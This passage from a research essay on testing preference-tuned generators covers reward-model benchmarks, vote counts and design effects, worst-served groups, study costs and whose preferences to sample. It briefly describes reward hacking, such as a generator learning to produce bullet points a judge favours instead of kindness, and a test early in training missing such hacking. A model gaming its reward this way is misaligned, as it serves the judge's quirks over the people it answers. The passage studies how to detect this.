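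The judges differed in how they reached their verdicts. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro found unsound reasons behind 59% of the worse judge's correct verdicts and 40% of the better judge's. A judge might, for example, prefer a kind reply because it has bullet points, and a generator trained on that judge could learn to produce bullet points instead of kindness. One pair of judges can't show how often this happens, but it shows that nearly equal benchmark scores don't guarantee similar results after tuning.

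In a broader study, Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores across 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers when each reward model picked the best of 16. The scores were much less useful in their reinforcement learning tests with 17 reward models. Suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different network than the generator or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better model after tuning.

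Researchers therefore need to judge the tuned generator's outputs at several strengths of optimisation, by varying both β and the training checkpoint. A test at β = 1 alone could miss the loss of minority choices at lower values, and a test early in training could miss reward hacking. Researchers can compare two methods fairly by matching their KL divergence from the reference model. Before seeing any test votes, they should also decide how to choose the final checkpoint.

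People should then compare the outputs in random order, without knowing which generator made each one. Some outputs should be tailored to somebody else, as in the PAMELA study, to separate the effect of personalisation from general improvement.

### The worst-served group

The results should include the win rate for the group that gained least or lost most, as well as the average. Researchers have to define the groups before the test. Age, gender and country are easy to record, but people in the same demographic group can have very different tastes. Researchers can instead group people by their choices on a separate set of pairs of outputs. If they used the test votes, the groups would partly reflect noise.

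When many groups are tested, the lowest result will look bad partly by chance. Suppose there are ten groups, the true win rate in each is 55%, and the standard error of each estimate is 1.8 points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 52% on average, even though the generator serves every group equally well. Researchers can check whether a low result was due to chance by collecting new votes from the group that came last.

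### How many votes it takes

Suppose people truly choose the tuned generator's output over the original's in a share p of comparisons. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of telling p from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need about this many independent votes:

(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Small differences take many votes to detect because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculates that telling a 65% win rate from 50% takes about 114 observations with 90% power. A 55% win rate would take about 1,050 with the same power, or 783 with 80% power.

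Votes from the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes the tuned generator's style will tend to choose it again and again. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of votes by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With 20 votes per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the number of votes needed rises from 783 to about 2,270, which takes 114 people. The table gives the same calculation for other win rates.

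| True win rate | Independent votes | Votes at 20 per person, ρ = 0.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | about 560 | 29 |
| 55% | 783 | about 2,270 | 114 |
| 54% | 1,225 | about 3,550 | 178 |
| 53% | 2,178 | about 6,320 | 316 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to personalisation, since they match the small gains in the PAMELA and PRISM-X studies.

These numbers apply to each group separately. Detecting a 55% win rate in each of ten groups would take about 1,140 people. Showing that one group's win rate is 5 points lower than another's takes about twice as many votes from each group.

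Extra votes from the same people can't make up for having too few people. However many votes each person casts, N people provide at most as much information as N/ρ independent votes. At ρ = 0.1, six people provide no more than 60 independent votes' worth, even if they make thousands of comparisons, as the six participants in the PAMELA study did. Detecting a 55% win rate at that ρ takes at least 79 people. With 100 votes each, 86 people would be enough, but they would cast almost four times as many votes in total as the 114 people would.

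Researchers should check the assumed value of ρ in a pilot study. Even a small correlation matters when the clusters are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses 48 items per medical question and a correlation of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 3.35. Too few clusters also make significance tests unreliable. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%.

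Prompts form clusters too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool. By the same reasoning, thousands of votes on ten prompts would be weak evidence about other prompts. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* reports that on popular benchmarks, error bars that account for related questions can be more than three times as wide as error bars that don't.

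The correlation between a person's votes, ρ, also measures how much people differ. If ρ is 0.1 and the tuned generator's average win rate is 55%, individual win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If those rates follow a bell curve, more than a third of people prefer the original generator. Twenty votes per person aren't enough to identify them, because someone with no preference would have about a 13% chance of choosing the tuned generator at least 13 times.

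The bound on the failure share needs even more votes, because it makes no allowance for missed successes. Suppose a researcher tests 60 criteria and counts a criterion as a success if a significant majority of votes favour the tuned generator. With 80% power, a method that works on all 60 would appear to fail on about 12. If the true win rate is 60% on every criterion, a good chance of 60 successes requires about 620 votes per criterion, or 37,000 in total. Researchers could instead accept some apparent failures and correct the estimated failure share for missed successes, which would need fewer votes but give a less precise bound.

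### What existing benchmarks leave out

The table compares nine existing benchmarks, datasets and studies with these requirements. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most from real conversations, and each of its ordinary questions has one right answer out of four. RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 kinds of request in English with more than 18,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample.

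| Benchmark or study | Source of the judgements | New people | Conflict and agreement | Who judged tuned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Correct answers, checked by models and researchers | Not tested | Agreement only | Automatic tests |
| RMB | GPT-4 | Not tested | Can't tell from one label per pair | Automatic tests, best-of-5 only |
| RMGAP | Language models | Not tested | Conflict only | Nobody |
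| Omni-Reward's benchmark | Three doctoral students | Not tested | Some conflict, mostly in text | Nobody |
| Personalized RewardBench | Users' written criteria | A different user for each pair | Can't tell from one user per question | A language model |
| PAMELA | About 200 people | 27 people | Both, with 15 ratings per image | Six people, all in the training data |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Possible if researchers split by person | Both, on 2,582 shared prompts | Nobody |
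| PRISM-X | 530 people | None | Can't tell, since everyone held their own conversations | The same 530 people |
| Arena leaderboard | Users of the site | Not separated from earlier voters | Can't tell from an average rating | Users of the site |

None of the nine rows in the table meets all the requirements. The reward model benchmarks mostly don't have people judge tuned outputs, and the studies that do mostly don't include new people. All nine report their main results as averages, so a badly served group could easily go unnoticed.

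Some of the gaps are deliberate. Malik and colleagues kept their safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, and they prefer questions with a correct answer because preferences are subjective. These choices make sense for measuring whether a reward model recognises errors, but they exclude the cases needed to test diverse preferences. Zhou and colleagues checked their benchmark with best-of-N selection instead of reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning is slow and unstable.

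PAMELA and Community Alignment are the best starting points. PAMELA already has new people and conflict pairs for images, so the most useful addition would be a blind test in which more than a hundred new people judge images made for them. Community Alignment has many people's judgments of the same text. Researchers could hold out some of its annotators, tune a model on the others' judgments, and invite the held-out annotators back to judge the model's outputs. PRISM-X also invited people back, but their data had been used in training.

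For claims about opinions instead of tastes, Wu and Bodhwani list OvertonBench, which tests whether a model covers the views people support, and the survey-based datasets OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which are used to compare a model's answers with those of subgroups and countries. They caution that recording people's demographics doesn't guarantee that each subgroup is large enough to measure.

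### What the test would cost

The human votes would cost about £10,500 in pay, assuming people take 30 seconds to compare two images and earn £12 an hour, the rate in PRISM-X. At that rate, 20 comparisons cost £2 per person, or about £230 for 114 people. Testing ten groups at three strengths of optimisation would therefore cost about £6,800. The test of 60 criteria would cost another £3,700 if 620 people each judged one pair per criterion. Platform fees and recruitment from small groups would add to the total, and long text answers take more time to judge than images. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford such a test before a major release, but nobody could run it on every version during development.

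Model judges can reduce the number of human ratings without replacing them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every output and people rate a random subset. The human ratings then correct the model's errors, so the estimate stays valid even if the model is a poor judge. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. If a study would need n human ratings on its own, it still needs at least

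n · (1 − R²)

In one of Kim's examples, where R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings. But personal preferences are harder to predict. In the study of personalised replies by Zhang, Liu and August, the best model judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, or an R² of 0.14. A study would then need at least 173 human ratings instead of 200, however many model ratings it used. Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings where the model predicts them poorly, which could well be for people with unusual tastes.

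Another way to save money is to reuse existing benchmarks. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weights benchmark questions so that the total score ranks language models the way a set of preferences would. When the preferences came from one reward model's helpfulness scores, the weighting raised the share of large-model pairs ranked correctly from 54% to 78%. However, the method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, and it was tested on preferences from reward models, not people. It can make a known preference cheaper to measure, but it doesn't reveal what an unstudied group wants.

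### Whose preferences to sample

Random sampling requires a population, and there is no agreed population of human preferences. It isn't clear how to count them, either. A researcher could treat "film grain" as one preference or split it into fine, coarse and coloured grain, and the share of failures would change even though people's tastes stayed the same. Wu and Bodhwani point out a similar problem with giving every perspective equal weight, since splitting a perspective in two increases its influence.

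Sampling people and their requests mostly solves the counting problem. A researcher can draw people at random from a defined group, collect requests from each, and report the share of people or requests that the generator serves badly. These shares stay the same however finely someone divides a category such as "film grain".

The researcher still has to choose which population to sample. A company might sample its current users, but people the generator serves badly may already have stopped using it. A national sample would include them, along with many people who never make images. Either choice is fine as long as the claim names the population. A researcher can test whether a generator "works for at least 95% of adults in France", but can't test whether it is "aligned with human preferences" until someone specifies whose preferences. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject universal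 claims, but it gives researchers little reason to avoid testing narrower ones.

The objection also has a moral version. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI systems should first meet a minimum standard, even though this rules out many preferences people have. For example, someone may want a demeaning picture of a real person, but few people would count refusing that request as a failure of alignment. Wu and Bodhwani usefully distinguish between describing what people want and deciding how a system should act on it.

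Researchers can maintain that distinction in a test by writing down the exclusions before they collect votes and reporting how many requests they excluded. Otherwise, a developer could make almost any generator look broadly aligned by excluding the preferences it fails to serve.
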